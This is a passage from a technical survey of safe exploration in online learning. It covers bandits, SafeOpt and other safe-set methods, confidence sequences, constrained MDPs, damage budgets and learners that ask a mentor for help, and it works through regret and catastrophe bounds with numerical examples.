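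More actions can make matters worse. In his diffusion analysis, a continuous-time approximation, Lattimore constructs a problem with one best action, one nearly as good, and many much worse. If the learning rate is too large, the learner chooses between the top two almost at random while it is moving away from the bad actions, and it may then stay with the wrong one for the whole horizon. Expected regret grows in proportion to T unless the learning rate is on the order of the squared difference between the top two. If the second-best action is the dangerous one, the expected number of catastrophes also grows in proportion to T.

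The most recent of these results removes the dependence on the horizon. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits in Diffusion Environment* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026) proves logarithmic expected regret for a constant learning rate below a fixed threshold, which again depends on the differences in reward and the number of actions. The paper also proves almost sure convergence at any constant learning rate, but gives no logarithmic bound on expected regret above the threshold. The regret bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of actions and exceeds 500 million for 30 actions, so with many actions the logarithmic term may matter only after an extremely long run.

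## Safe starting knowledge and shrinking error allowances

In the bandit problems, the learner could find out how dangerous an action was only by taking it. But real actions often resemble each other. For example, a motor that runs cool at one speed is unlikely to burn out at a slightly higher one. A learner that knows one safe action, and how much conditions can change between similar actions, can assess other actions before trying them. However, it has to give up on finding the best action in every problem, because it may have no safe way to reach that action.

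### Expanding from a safe start

Suppose a motor burns out if its temperature goes above 100°C, and a learner sets its speed in each round. We count a burnt-out motor as a survivable catastrophe. The learner knows that speed 10 is safe, that the temperature changes by at most 3°C per unit of speed, and that sensor errors are random and average out to zero. It repeats the following steps:

1. Measure the temperature at a speed in the safe set, which at first contains only speed 10.
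2. Compute a confidence interval for the true temperature at that speed.
3. Use the limit of 3°C per unit to work out an upper bound for the temperature at other speeds.
4. Add every speed whose upper bound is at most 100°C to the safe set.

If the upper end of the interval at speed 10 is 70°C, speeds up to 20 are safe, because 70 + 3 × 10 = 100. Measurements at speed 20 might then give an upper end of 85°C, which extends the safe set to speed 25. The steps shrink as the temperature approaches the limit. The method works because temperature is a warning sign that the learner can observe without burning out the motor. A learner that could observe only whether the motor had failed would have nothing to measure in safe rounds.

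The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It looks for the action with the highest score while keeping every score above a safety threshold, so it uses lower bounds where the motor example uses upper ones. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar actions have similar scores, gives an estimate and a standard deviation for each action's score. In each round, SafeOpt considers the safe actions that might have the highest score and those that might enlarge the safe set if measured, then measures the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues found in their experiments that a simpler learner that only pursued high scores sometimes got stuck, because it never measured the low-scoring actions at the edge of its safe set.

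The main theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action in an unlimited run has a true score at or above the threshold, and after enough rounds the learner can name an action that scores within ε of the best one it could safely reach.

The best reachable action may not be the best action overall. If a motor overheats between speeds 30 and 40 but runs cool at 50, a learner that starts below 30 can never reach 50. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this problem by requiring a larger set of safe starting actions. If the constraint is linear, the number of starting actions needs to grow only in proportion to the number of adjustable settings. Measurements at a few well-spread points determine a linear function everywhere.

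### Error allowances that add up to δ

A confidence interval can miss the true value through bad luck. Suppose the learner makes its intervals in round t wide enough that the chance of any of them missing is at most δ_t. Its chance of choosing an unsafe speed in that round is then at most δ_t as well. Constant allowances would have an infinite sum, so a common remedy is to let them shrink:

δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²).

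Since the terms 1/t² sum to π²/6, these allowances sum to δ. Therefore E[N] ≤ δ, and the probability of no catastrophe is at least 1 − δ.

Smaller allowances require wider intervals, but the difference is modest. Take n measurements that all lie in a range of width R. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average exceeds the observed one by more than

R × √(ln(1/δ_t)/(2n))

with probability at most δ_t. For δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 5.1 in round 1 and 32.7 in round one million. With equal data, the margin above the observed average is therefore √(32.7/5.1), or about 2.5, times as wide in round one million as in round 1. In round one trillion it is 3.4 times as wide. Alternatively, the learner can keep the margin of round 1 in round one million if it has 6.4 times as much data. (The learner's results also influence how often it measures each action. Allowing for this adds a similar logarithmic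 cost.)

A designer who knows the horizon T could use δ/T in every round. In a run of a million rounds, the shrinking allowance gives a margin one third wider than δ/T does in the last round, but a narrower one in the first 779 rounds. So not knowing when the run will end is only a small disadvantage.

The bound E[N] ≤ δ assumes that the learner recomputes its safe set from scratch in every round. SafeOpt instead intersects each new interval with all earlier ones, so its intervals can only get narrower. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains, for a similar algorithm, that the safe set then cannot shrink. This makes it easier to prove that the learner finds a good action, but any action that an early interval wrongly admits stays in the safe set. The chance of an unsafe action in round t is therefore at most δ_1 + … + δ_t, which rises towards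 δ instead of falling to zero. The 1 − δ guarantee still holds, but the bound on E[N_T] becomes δT, as with the permanently faulty system.

Later measurements may reveal the mistake. If a new interval does not overlap the old ones, at least one of the intervals is wrong. The published pseudocode for SafeOpt has no instruction for this case, but an operator could treat it as an alarm and return to the starting actions.

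### Confidence sequences

Dividing δ among the rounds is somewhat wasteful. An average over a million measurements hardly changes when one more arrives, so the intervals in neighbouring rounds nearly always succeed or fail together, yet Boole's inequality adds their failure probabilities in full. A confidence sequence avoids this. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a sequence of confidence intervals that is valid uniformly over unlimited time. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that it differs from ordinary intervals in where the words "for all t" appear. An ordinary 99% interval has a 99% probability of containing the true value at each t taken alone, whereas a 99% confidence sequence has a 99% probability of containing it at all t together.

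One way to construct such a sequence is through betting. For each candidate value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value at odds that are fair if the value is correct. If it is correct, a gambler who never goes into debt has at most a chance δ of ever reaching 1/δ units. The interval in round t contains every candidate value whose gambler has not yet reached 1/δ. The true value therefore stays in the interval forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

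For normally distributed noise of known size, a classical sequence of this type extends about 4.8 standard errors on each side of the average after a million measurements, at δ = 0.01. This compares with 7.8 standard errors using the allowance 6δ/(π²t²) and 2.6 for an ordinary 99% interval.

The narrower intervals don't keep the expected number of failed rounds finite. With one measurement per round, the classical sequence has about 3 expected failed rounds in a million, and the expected number grows almost as fast as √T. Most runs have no failures, but in the rare runs that do, the failures come in long clusters. The sequence therefore gives a 1 − δ guarantee, but E[N] would be infinite if every failed interval led to a catastrophe. The wider intervals have at most 0.01 expected failed rounds over an unlimited run. A designer who wants both a finite expectation and a high chance of survival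 can use the wider intervals or make sure that someone stops the system after its first failure.

### Safe policies in constrained reinforcement learning

A motor setting has the same effect whenever the learner chooses it. In reinforcement learning, an action also changes the situation the learner faces next, so researchers place constraints on whole policies. In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner follows a policy for an episode of H steps, and each step may incur a cost. A policy satisfies the constraint if its expected cost per episode is at most τ. We can treat each episode as one round.

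Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, assume that the learner knows a policy whose expected cost is below τ by a margin d. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, follows this policy until it has enough data. From then on, it considers only policies that satisfy the constraint under a pessimistic cost estimate, and picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode violates the constraint, and regret over T episodes grows as √T/d, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm must know T in advance because its confidence intervals divide the error probability among T episodes.

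The safety guarantee applies from the first episode, but the performance guarantee may be uninformative for a long time. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, the leading term of the regret bound, ignoring constants and logarithms, exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 40 million episodes.

A learner with zero violations may also still cause catastrophes, because the constraint only limits expected cost per episode. If a catastrophe costs 1 and τ is 0.001, a learner that never violates the constraint may still have 1,000 expected catastrophes in a million episodes. τ cannot be zero, because the starting policy must have an expected cost strictly below it. The method is therefore better suited to limiting warning signs, such as temperature, than catastrophes themselves.

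Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, allow the learner's losses to change arbitrarily between episodes, while costs and transitions follow fixed distributions. Their algorithm S-OPS chooses at random, before each episode, between the known safe policy and a promising new one. Suppose the limit is 1, the safe policy costs 0.2, and the pessimistic estimate for the new policy is 5. S-OPS then runs the safe policy with probability 5/6, and the expected cost is at most

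5/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 5 = 1.

The constraint holds on average over the random choice, but in one episode out of six the learner runs a policy whose cost may be five times the limit. This is hard to justify if the cost represents irreversible harm.

Stradi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a learner with no known safe policy cannot stay safe in every episode and also keep its regret growing more slowly than T, even in a simple bandit problem. Their algorithm CV-OPS therefore allows some violations while it searches for a safe policy, then switches to S-OPS. The bound on the length of the search does not depend on T, but it exceeds 45 billion episodes when each episode has 10 steps, δ = 0.01 and the best attainable margin is 1. The actual search may be much shorter, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.

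The most recent work concerns learners whose known safe policy has only a small margin d, although a policy with a much larger margin ρ exists. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, describe MA-OPS, which uses the known policy to find one with a margin of at least ρ/2 without violating the constraint, then adopts that policy as its new safe baseline. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and T = 1,000,000 episodes, the factor in the regret bound that depends on these three quantities falls from √T/d = 100,000 to √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) = 2,200. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence except by logarithmic factors. They compare MA-OPS with DOPE+, a 2025 algorithm by Yu and colleagues that has regret of order √T/d + 1/d² and is designed for losses with a fixed distribution.

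The table below omits logarithms and problem-size factors, and it assumes margins below 1. The guarantees hold with high probability.

| Algorithm | What the learner knows at the start | Violation | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | a safe policy and its cost | none in any episode | √T/d + 1/d² |
| OptPess-PrimalDual (Liu and colleagues) | the cost of a safe policy, but not the policy | bounded net violation | √T/d + 1/d² |
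| S-OPS (Stradi and colleagues) | a safe policy and its cost | none in any episode | √T/d, in the newer analysis by Zuo and Stradi |
| CV-OPS (Stradi and colleagues) | that a safe policy exists | bounded, without offsetting | √T/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴ |
| MA-OPS (Zuo and Stradi) | a safe policy and an upper bound on its cost | none in any episode | √T/ρ + 1/(dρ) |

### Net violation and the number of violations

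OptPess-PrimalDual has a bounded net violation, but this guarantee still allows frequent violations. Net violation is the sum over episodes of expected cost minus the limit, counted as zero if the sum is negative, so episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. If a learner's expected cost is 0.5 above the limit in every odd episode and 0.5 below it in every even one, its net violation never exceeds 0.5, yet it violates the constraint 500,000 times in a million episodes.

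The algorithm relies on this kind of offsetting. In episode k, it lowers the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√k. These reductions add up to order √T, enough to cancel the accumulated effect of estimation errors, which grows at the same rate. The early excesses still count toward the total, but later caution offsets them. This makes sense for a budget of money or energy but not for catastrophes. Stradi and colleagues give the example of a car, where avoiding a later crash does not undo an earlier one.

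They therefore use positive violation, which counts only the excesses. If the total positive violation is at most C, at most C/s episodes can exceed the limit by s or more. With C = 10, at most 100 episodes can exceed it by 0.1 or more. There can still be infinitely many small violations, since excesses of 1/k² in every episode k have a finite sum. If each catastrophe has a cost of 1, the expected number of catastrophes is at most τT + C, which still grows with T when τ is positive.

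### A fixed budget for damage

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* places a probability-one limit on damage itself. If each catastrophe counts as one unit of damage and the budget for the whole run is Δ units, then N ≤ Δ almost surely, so E[N] ≤ Δ. The learner tracks the remaining budget. In each state, it takes only actions whose minimal budget (the smallest budget that is sure to be enough from there on) is no larger than what remains.

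For each state an action could lead to, one takes the smallest minimal budget among the actions available there and adds 1 if damage could occur on the way to that state. The action's minimal budget is the largest of these sums. Suppose a robot can leave a yard by a direct path that may damage it once, or try a detour that may damage it once and bring it back to the yard. The direct path needs a budget of 1. The detour needs a budget of 2, because the robot may be damaged on the detour and again on the direct path. A robot with one unit of budget left must therefore take the direct path.

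The calculation depends only on which events are possible, so it can be right even if the model's probabilities are wrong. But if the model leaves out a possible source of damage, the budget may be too small. The paper also assumes that every run eventually ends under any policy.

A companion paper, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), deals with a learner that has to discover unsafe actions through the damage they cause. Like the bandit learner that abandons an action after one catastrophe, this learner marks an action as unsafe once it causes damage. It also marks any action that can lead to a state where every action is unsafe. If each state has at least one safe action, a learner that avoids marked actions suffers damage at most once for each unsafe combination of state and action.

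### When the assumptions are false

The error allowances cover random measurement error but not false starting assumptions. Suppose that a bearing begins to rub at speed 20, where the motor's temperature is 85°C, and that the temperature then rises by 8°C per unit of speed. At speed 25 the motor reaches 125°C, but the rule still admits that speed because it calculates 85 + 3 × 5 = 100°C. More measurements at speed 20 don't reveal the mistake, because they only confirm the 85°C. Similarly, if a sensor always reads 10°C too low, more data narrow the interval around the wrong temperature. If the learner keeps using a speed that was wrongly admitted in this way, the expected number of catastrophes grows in proportion to T.

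If the assumptions are false with probability ε, the chance of a catastrophe at some point can be as high as δ + ε. With δ at one in a million and ε at 1%, nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the assumptions are false, so reducing δ further barely lowers the total.

SafeOpt's assumptions are especially hard to verify. Its confidence intervals require an upper bound B on the norm of the unknown score function, which roughly measures how much the function varies under the chosen model. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from what they typically know about a system. The paper concludes that nobody can ensure such algorithms are safe in practice while their safety depends on this bound, and it refers to numerical experiments in which a wrong bound led to significant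 safety violations.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that all implementations they knew of had replaced the theoretical intervals with heuristics, which voids the guarantee. They were replaced because the original formula makes them very wide. If B and the term for the model's complexity are both 1 and δ is 0.01, the interval in round 1 extends about 171 standard deviations on each side. With 100 reachable actions, noise variance 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a near-optimal choice only after more than a trillion rounds, while Sui and colleagues ran their synthetic tests for 100 rounds.

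Defenders of the approach can point out that learning about untried actions is impossible without some assumption, and that better mathematics has removed part of the problem. A formula from 2017 gives about 4.6 standard deviations where the original gives 171, if the noise scale is also 1. Fiedler and colleagues use a modern interval of this kind in Real-β-SafeOpt. This version still needs the norm bound, so they also propose LoSBO, whose safety depends on limits on the slope and on the size of measurement errors. If readings are never wrong by more than 2°C, a reading of 80°C at speed 20 proves that speed 26 is safe, because 80 + 2 + 3 × 6 = 100. This calculation has no failure probability, so no catastrophe can happen if both limits are correct. Engineers can often relate such limits to the physics of a machine, which is much harder with a norm. In Fiedler and colleagues' experiments,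 LoSBO was safe and performed better than existing methods on several types of function.

There is also some evidence that heuristic versions work well. Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity from rats with spinal cord injuries. It very rarely chose an unsafe option in the film test, with similar results for the rats, while a standard algorithm without safety constraints chose many. Very rare failures are acceptable when the harm is a film somebody dislikes, but not when each failure is a catastrophe, because even a small constant failure rate has an infinite sum.

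Other researchers try to learn the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it during the run, but still assumes that the unknown function belongs to the model's space of functions. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability. Such proofs need a further assumption, because any finite set of measurements also fits a function with a sharp spike between the measured points.

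Data can refute an assumption more easily than they can confirm it. If temperature changes by at most 3°C per unit of speed and readings are never wrong by more than 2°C, readings at speeds one unit apart can differ by at most 3 + 2 + 2 = 7°C. A larger difference proves that at least one of these limits is false, and the learner can then return to its starting speed. In the bearing example, the learner might jump from speed 20 to 25 and discover the error by burning out the motor. If it moved up one unit at a time, it would measure 93°C at speed 21, an increase of 8°C that would reveal the error while the motor was still below its temperature limit.

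*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) drops the smoothness assumption altogether. It adjusts the width of the intervals according to how often the learner has recently violated the constraint, which keeps the share of violations near a chosen target whatever the unknown function looks like. But the target has to be above zero, so the number of violations still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

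## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

The guarantees in the previous section depend on the learner's prior knowledge. A learner without that knowledge may be able to get it from a mentor, which is a person or trusted program that can tell it what to do in the current round.

In the earlier threshold problem, the threshold lies between 0 and 1, inputs are uniform, and every wrong label is a catastrophe. The learner had to guess when an input fell in the gap where its data left the label open. Suppose it can now ask a mentor who knows the threshold. If it asks whenever an input falls in the gap, and otherwise gives the label that its data imply, it never makes a mistake, so N is 0 in every run.

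This learner doesn't need to see the true label after each round, because it already knows the label outside the gap and the mentor supplies it inside the gap. The gap's average length after n rounds, 2/(n + 2), is also the probability that the learner asks in the next round. These probabilities still have an infinite sum, but they are now probabilities of questions instead of catastrophes. The expected number of questions in T rounds grows like 2 ln T, with about 27 in a million rounds and 54 in a trillion. The gap never closes completely, so the learner almost surely asks infinitely many questions.

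Other problems require many more questions. In the lock problem with a trillion codes, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most one mistake. But a learner that must avoid every mistake has to ask about each new code until it meets the right one, which could take 999,999,999,999 questions. A small Littlestone dimension limits the number of mistakes but not the number of questions. To ask less often, a learner has to act without certainty when a situation closely resembles one the mentor has already handled.

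### The chance of survival as the objective

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) develop the idea of asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the learner sees an input, a list of n numbers that describes the situation. It then chooses an action or asks the mentor, who follows a fixed policy. The payoff of an action is the probability that it causes no catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs over T rounds is the survival probability.

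Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's on the same inputs. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the learner with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The learner never observes payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

To transfer an answer from one situation to another, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If the learner takes the action the mentor chose for one input and uses it for another at distance r, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice for the second input by at most Lr, for some constant L. If the input is the size of a spot on an X-ray and L is 0.01 per millimetre, applying advice about a 3 mm spot to a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

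This is a strong assumption near a boundary where the mentor switches from one action to another, because both actions must be almost equally safe there. The threshold problem violates it, since a wrong label is a certain catastrophe however close the input is to the threshold. The threshold learner still succeeds because its problem is unusually easy. In general, though, some such assumption is necessary. Plaut and colleagues show that if every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple class and the inputs are well spread out.

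### Why a good mentor is not enough

Even with local generalisation, a learner that asks few questions cannot always stay safe. The main negative result of Plaut and colleagues is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the learner's worst-case expected regret tends to 1 as T grows. So for large T, there are problems in which the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the learner is almost certain to cause one. This holds even if the inputs are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, and even if the learner knows L and all the inputs in advance.

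The proof divides the interval into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is perfectly safe there. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin tosses can differ between neighbouring sections without violating local generalisation. Asking the mentor in one section therefore gives no information about the others.

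With a million rounds, 10,000 questions, L = 1 and 100,000 sections, the learner has to guess in at least 90,000 sections, so it takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. A wrong action has an average risk of 2.5 in a million, and these risks add up to about 1.1. The learner has about a 32% chance of surviving, whereas the mentor is certain to survive.

With a trillion rounds, 100 million questions and 10 billion sections, the learner asks in a smaller share of the rounds, and each wrong action is 100,000 times less dangerous. But the learner takes about 495 billion wrong actions. Their risks add up to about 12.4, so the chance of survival falls to about 4 in a million.

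The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With too few sections, the learner could ask about all of them. With as many sections as rounds, wrong actions would do so little harm that a learner that was always wrong would still survive with probability at least exp(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1.

The hardest problem changes with T, as it does in the worst-case error bounds for prediction. If the number of sections were fixed and the learner knew where they were, it could ask the mentor once in each and never make a mistake. The theorem therefore rules out a single guarantee that covers all these problems, but it does not show that any particular problem leads to an infinite total.

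### Following a policy and checking for familiarity

In the construction, the mentor's policy could be any combination of choices across an ever larger number of sections. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by restricting the policies. They assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows, and that one of two further conditions holds:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d. The inputs may then be arbitrary.
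- The class has a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its policies can label in every possible way. The inputs must then come from distributions that are not too concentrated, so that no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

Thresholds between 0 and 1 have an infinite Littlestone dimension, but their VC dimension is 1, so they can satisfy the second condition.

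The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard learning method that gives each policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that make errors. If the class is infinite, a finite set of policies approximates it. For two possible actions, each round works roughly as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
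2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and finds the action that this policy recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar recorded input for which the mentor chose that action. If even this input is too far away, the learner asks the mentor and records the answer.
4. If there is a close enough match, the learner takes the recommended action.

Hedge limits how often the learner departs from the mentor's policy, and the distance check limits how much risk each departure adds. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the learner departs on the order of 100 times, ignoring constants and logarithms. The largest permitted distance is about 0.0001, so by local generalisation each departure adds at most about 0.0001 × L to the risk. The total added risk is then at most of order 0.01 × L.

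In general, Plaut and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most of order

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

where the factor 1/σ applies only under the second condition. The expected number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), apart from a logarithm and a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. The table gives the leading powers of T without the other factors.

| Numbers in each input | Rounds | Regret | Share of rounds with a question |
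|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a million | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 | a trillion | 0.0001 | 1% |
| 10 | a million | 0.52 | 72% |
| 10 | a trillion | 0.27 | 52% |

The results are much worse when each input has ten numbers because the learner needs far more recorded answers to have one close to every likely input. If we include the logarithm and set the other factors to 1, the regret bound falls below 1 only after about 4 × 10⁴¹ rounds. Regret can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information before then.

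### From a fixed horizon to an endless run

The theorem shows that total regret goes to zero as the run gets longer, comparing different runs that are each planned for their own horizon T. Within a single run, the learner's accumulated risk can only grow if the mentor is perfectly safe. A learner preparing for a trillion rounds is more cautious from the start than one preparing for a million, because it accepts only matches within about 0.00000001 rather than 0.0001. The theorem doesn't cover what happens if a learner prepared for a million rounds keeps running beyond them.

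A different theorem in the same paper makes it possible to extend the guarantee to an endless run, although the following derivation is not part of that paper. The theorem concerns additive regret, the expected sum over rounds of the learner's risk minus the risk of the mentor's action for the same input. The bound has the same order as before:

C × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × ln T,

where C stands for all the constant factors. Divide the run into epochs of 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. At the start of each epoch, the learner discards its data and restarts the algorithm with the length of the epoch as its horizon. The inputs may depend on earlier events, but the theorem allows for this, so the bound applies to every epoch. For epoch k, which lasts 2^k rounds, it equals

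C × 2^(−k/(2n+1)) × k ln 2.

The exponential factor shrinks faster than k grows, so the bounds have a finite sum. For one-dimensional inputs the sum is about 13C. (This assumes that C is large enough for the bound to hold in the short early epochs too.)

Most of the total comes from the early epochs, so the designer can reduce it by making the first epoch longer. If the first epoch has 2³⁰ (about a billion) rounds, the total falls to about 0.11C. Asking the mentor remains rare in the long run because, counting only the leading power of T, the number of questions across all epochs so far is only about 2.3 times the number in the latest one.

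Longer inputs also reduce this advantage. With ten numbers per input, the sum is about 636C if the first epoch has two rounds and still about 474C if it has 2³⁰ rounds.

If catastrophes are survivable, E[N] equals the additive regret plus the sum of the risks that the mentor's actions would have carried in the same situations, so the expected total is finite only if the mentor's risks are summable. A mentor whose actions have a constant risk of 10⁻⁹ adds one expected catastrophe every billion rounds, however well the learner imitates them. Plaut and colleagues suggest that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

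When regret is measured by the product of payoffs, it can be low even if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor runs a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in each of a billion rounds, its probability of surviving them all is about exp(−1,000). Even a reckless learner then has almost no regret, because its survival probability can't be much lower than the mentor's.

### Actions with lasting effects

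In the model so far, regret compares the learner and the mentor on the inputs that the learner meets. If the learner drives onto a melting lake, where even the mentor would be in danger, the comparison doesn't count the danger that comes from having driven there.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap. It studies Markov decision processes in which the learner can never leave some states and nobody resets it. The learner and the mentor start in the same state and then follow their own paths. If the mentor's first action leads to a state with a reward of 1 in every later round, and the learner's first action leads to a state with a reward of 0 forever, the regret is T − 1.

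The first of the proof's three steps starts from a learner that normally sees the correct action in every round and shows that it still works if it asks the mentor only in randomly chosen rounds. If it asks in one round in ten, the bound on its mistakes is ten times as large. The second step adds the distance check, which limits the harm of each mistake.

The third step doesn't change the algorithm. The learner never observes payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the safety bound covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. One can therefore choose payoffs that measure how the learner's actions change the states it is likely to reach. The bound then limits how far the learner's path can drift from the mentor's, provided that the effects of actions also vary gradually between similar states.

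The newer bounds involve fewer questions but a larger excess risk. For one-dimensional states and a trillion rounds, the leading powers of T are 10⁹ questions and an excess risk of 0.001, compared with 10¹⁰ and 0.0001 in the 2024 result. Regret in reward is at most of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

again up to a logarithm and constants. This grows without limit, but such growth is compatible with a falling probability of disaster. If a learner has a chance of T^(−1/4) of entering a trap at the start and losing all later reward, its expected loss is about T^(3/4), which is the bound for n = 1.

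### Bayesian agents that ask for help

A learner can keep a list of possible worlds and ask the mentor when those worlds differ in ways that matter, instead of measuring similarity. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe such an agent for very general environments, where the rules may depend on the entire history. They assume that the true world is on the agent's countable list and that the mentor's policy is on a second countable list.

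In each round the agent takes its most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches β. It then looks for the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these worlds. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws a world and a mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates how well that policy would do in that world. It asks if the result exceeds the value of its own plan by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

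Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking tends to zero. They give no rate for this decline. If the probability fell like 1/t, for example, the expected number of questions would still be infinite.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Choose any event that a computer can recognise within certain limits of time and memory. With probability at least

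1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

the agent never causes it for the first time, although the mentor may. Here w is the prior weight of the true world, and c depends on the event. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even know what it is.

The proof uses an imaginary world that is identical to the true one until the event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until then, the two worlds fit the data equally well, so the imaginary world keeps c times the weight of the true one. The true world's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value, so if β is close enough to 1, the imaginary world remains among those the agent considers. Any plan that would cause the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

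This guarantee covers an unlimited run, but it can require extreme pessimism. Suppose w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and c is 2⁻²⁰. To limit the probability of failure to 1%, the agent may ignore worlds with a combined weight of at most about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹. An agent this cautious might keep asking the mentor for a very long time before it acts alone. Cohen and Hutter point out that having the mentor take every action for an initial period could greatly increase the weight of the true world.

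The theorem also protects only against the first occurrence of the event. In the imaginary world, no reward follows the event, so the next reward rules that world out. For survivable catastrophes, the theorem therefore gives a 1 − δ guarantee (as long as the mentor causes none) but does not ensure that E[N] is finite.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a learner that only tries to imitate a demonstrator. It deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose two plausible models of the demonstrator give action A probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, and action B probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5. A learner that uses the lower figure for each action takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. The main result is that if an event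 would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control, its probability with the imitator in control is also limited. The learner's questions rapidly become less frequent.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) allows the learner to do better than its adviser. The adviser never takes an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action, but it may otherwise choose poorly. The learner considers finitely many hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, with finitely many states and actions. It takes an action on its own only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers. Since the adviser avoids traps, any such action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among those hypotheses.

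The learner discards hypotheses that become too improbable, which leaves a small chance that it discards the true one and later enters a trap. Kosoy measures regret on a scale from 0 to 1, with a discount factor γ. The bound on regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of questions to the mentor is, with high probability, of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1 − γ is 10⁻¹², which corresponds to an average run of a trillion rounds, these powers are 0.001 and 1,000.

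The regret bound also contains the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses and the other factors set to 1, the bound is informative only when runs average more than 10¹⁸ rounds. Because the learner needs to know γ in advance and the regret is discounted, the result doesn't establish a finite total for an endless run.

| Learner | Main assumptions | Limit on harm | Questions |
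|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold learner | uniform inputs, mentor always right | no catastrophe | about 2 ln T |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | known policy class, local generalisation, fixed T | excess risk of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) | order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | the same, but actions may have lasting effects | excess risk of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) | order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Cohen and Hutter | true world and mentor policy on countable lists | probably never the first to cause a given event | probability tends to zero at an unknown rate |
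| Kosoy | finitely many hypotheses, adviser avoids traps | discounted regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) | order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |

### Putting a price on catastrophe

A model that builds on an idea of Jessica Taylor's treats catastrophe as a loss to weigh against reward. It is a bandit problem in which rewards and risks may change from round to round. After choosing an action, the learner can either take it and learn nothing, or use the round to check it, perhaps in a simulator or with a human reviewer. A check reveals the action's reward and risk but earns no reward. One action is always perfectly safe. The learner also has estimates of how often it needs to check, which must never be too low and may be too high only by a constant factor overall.

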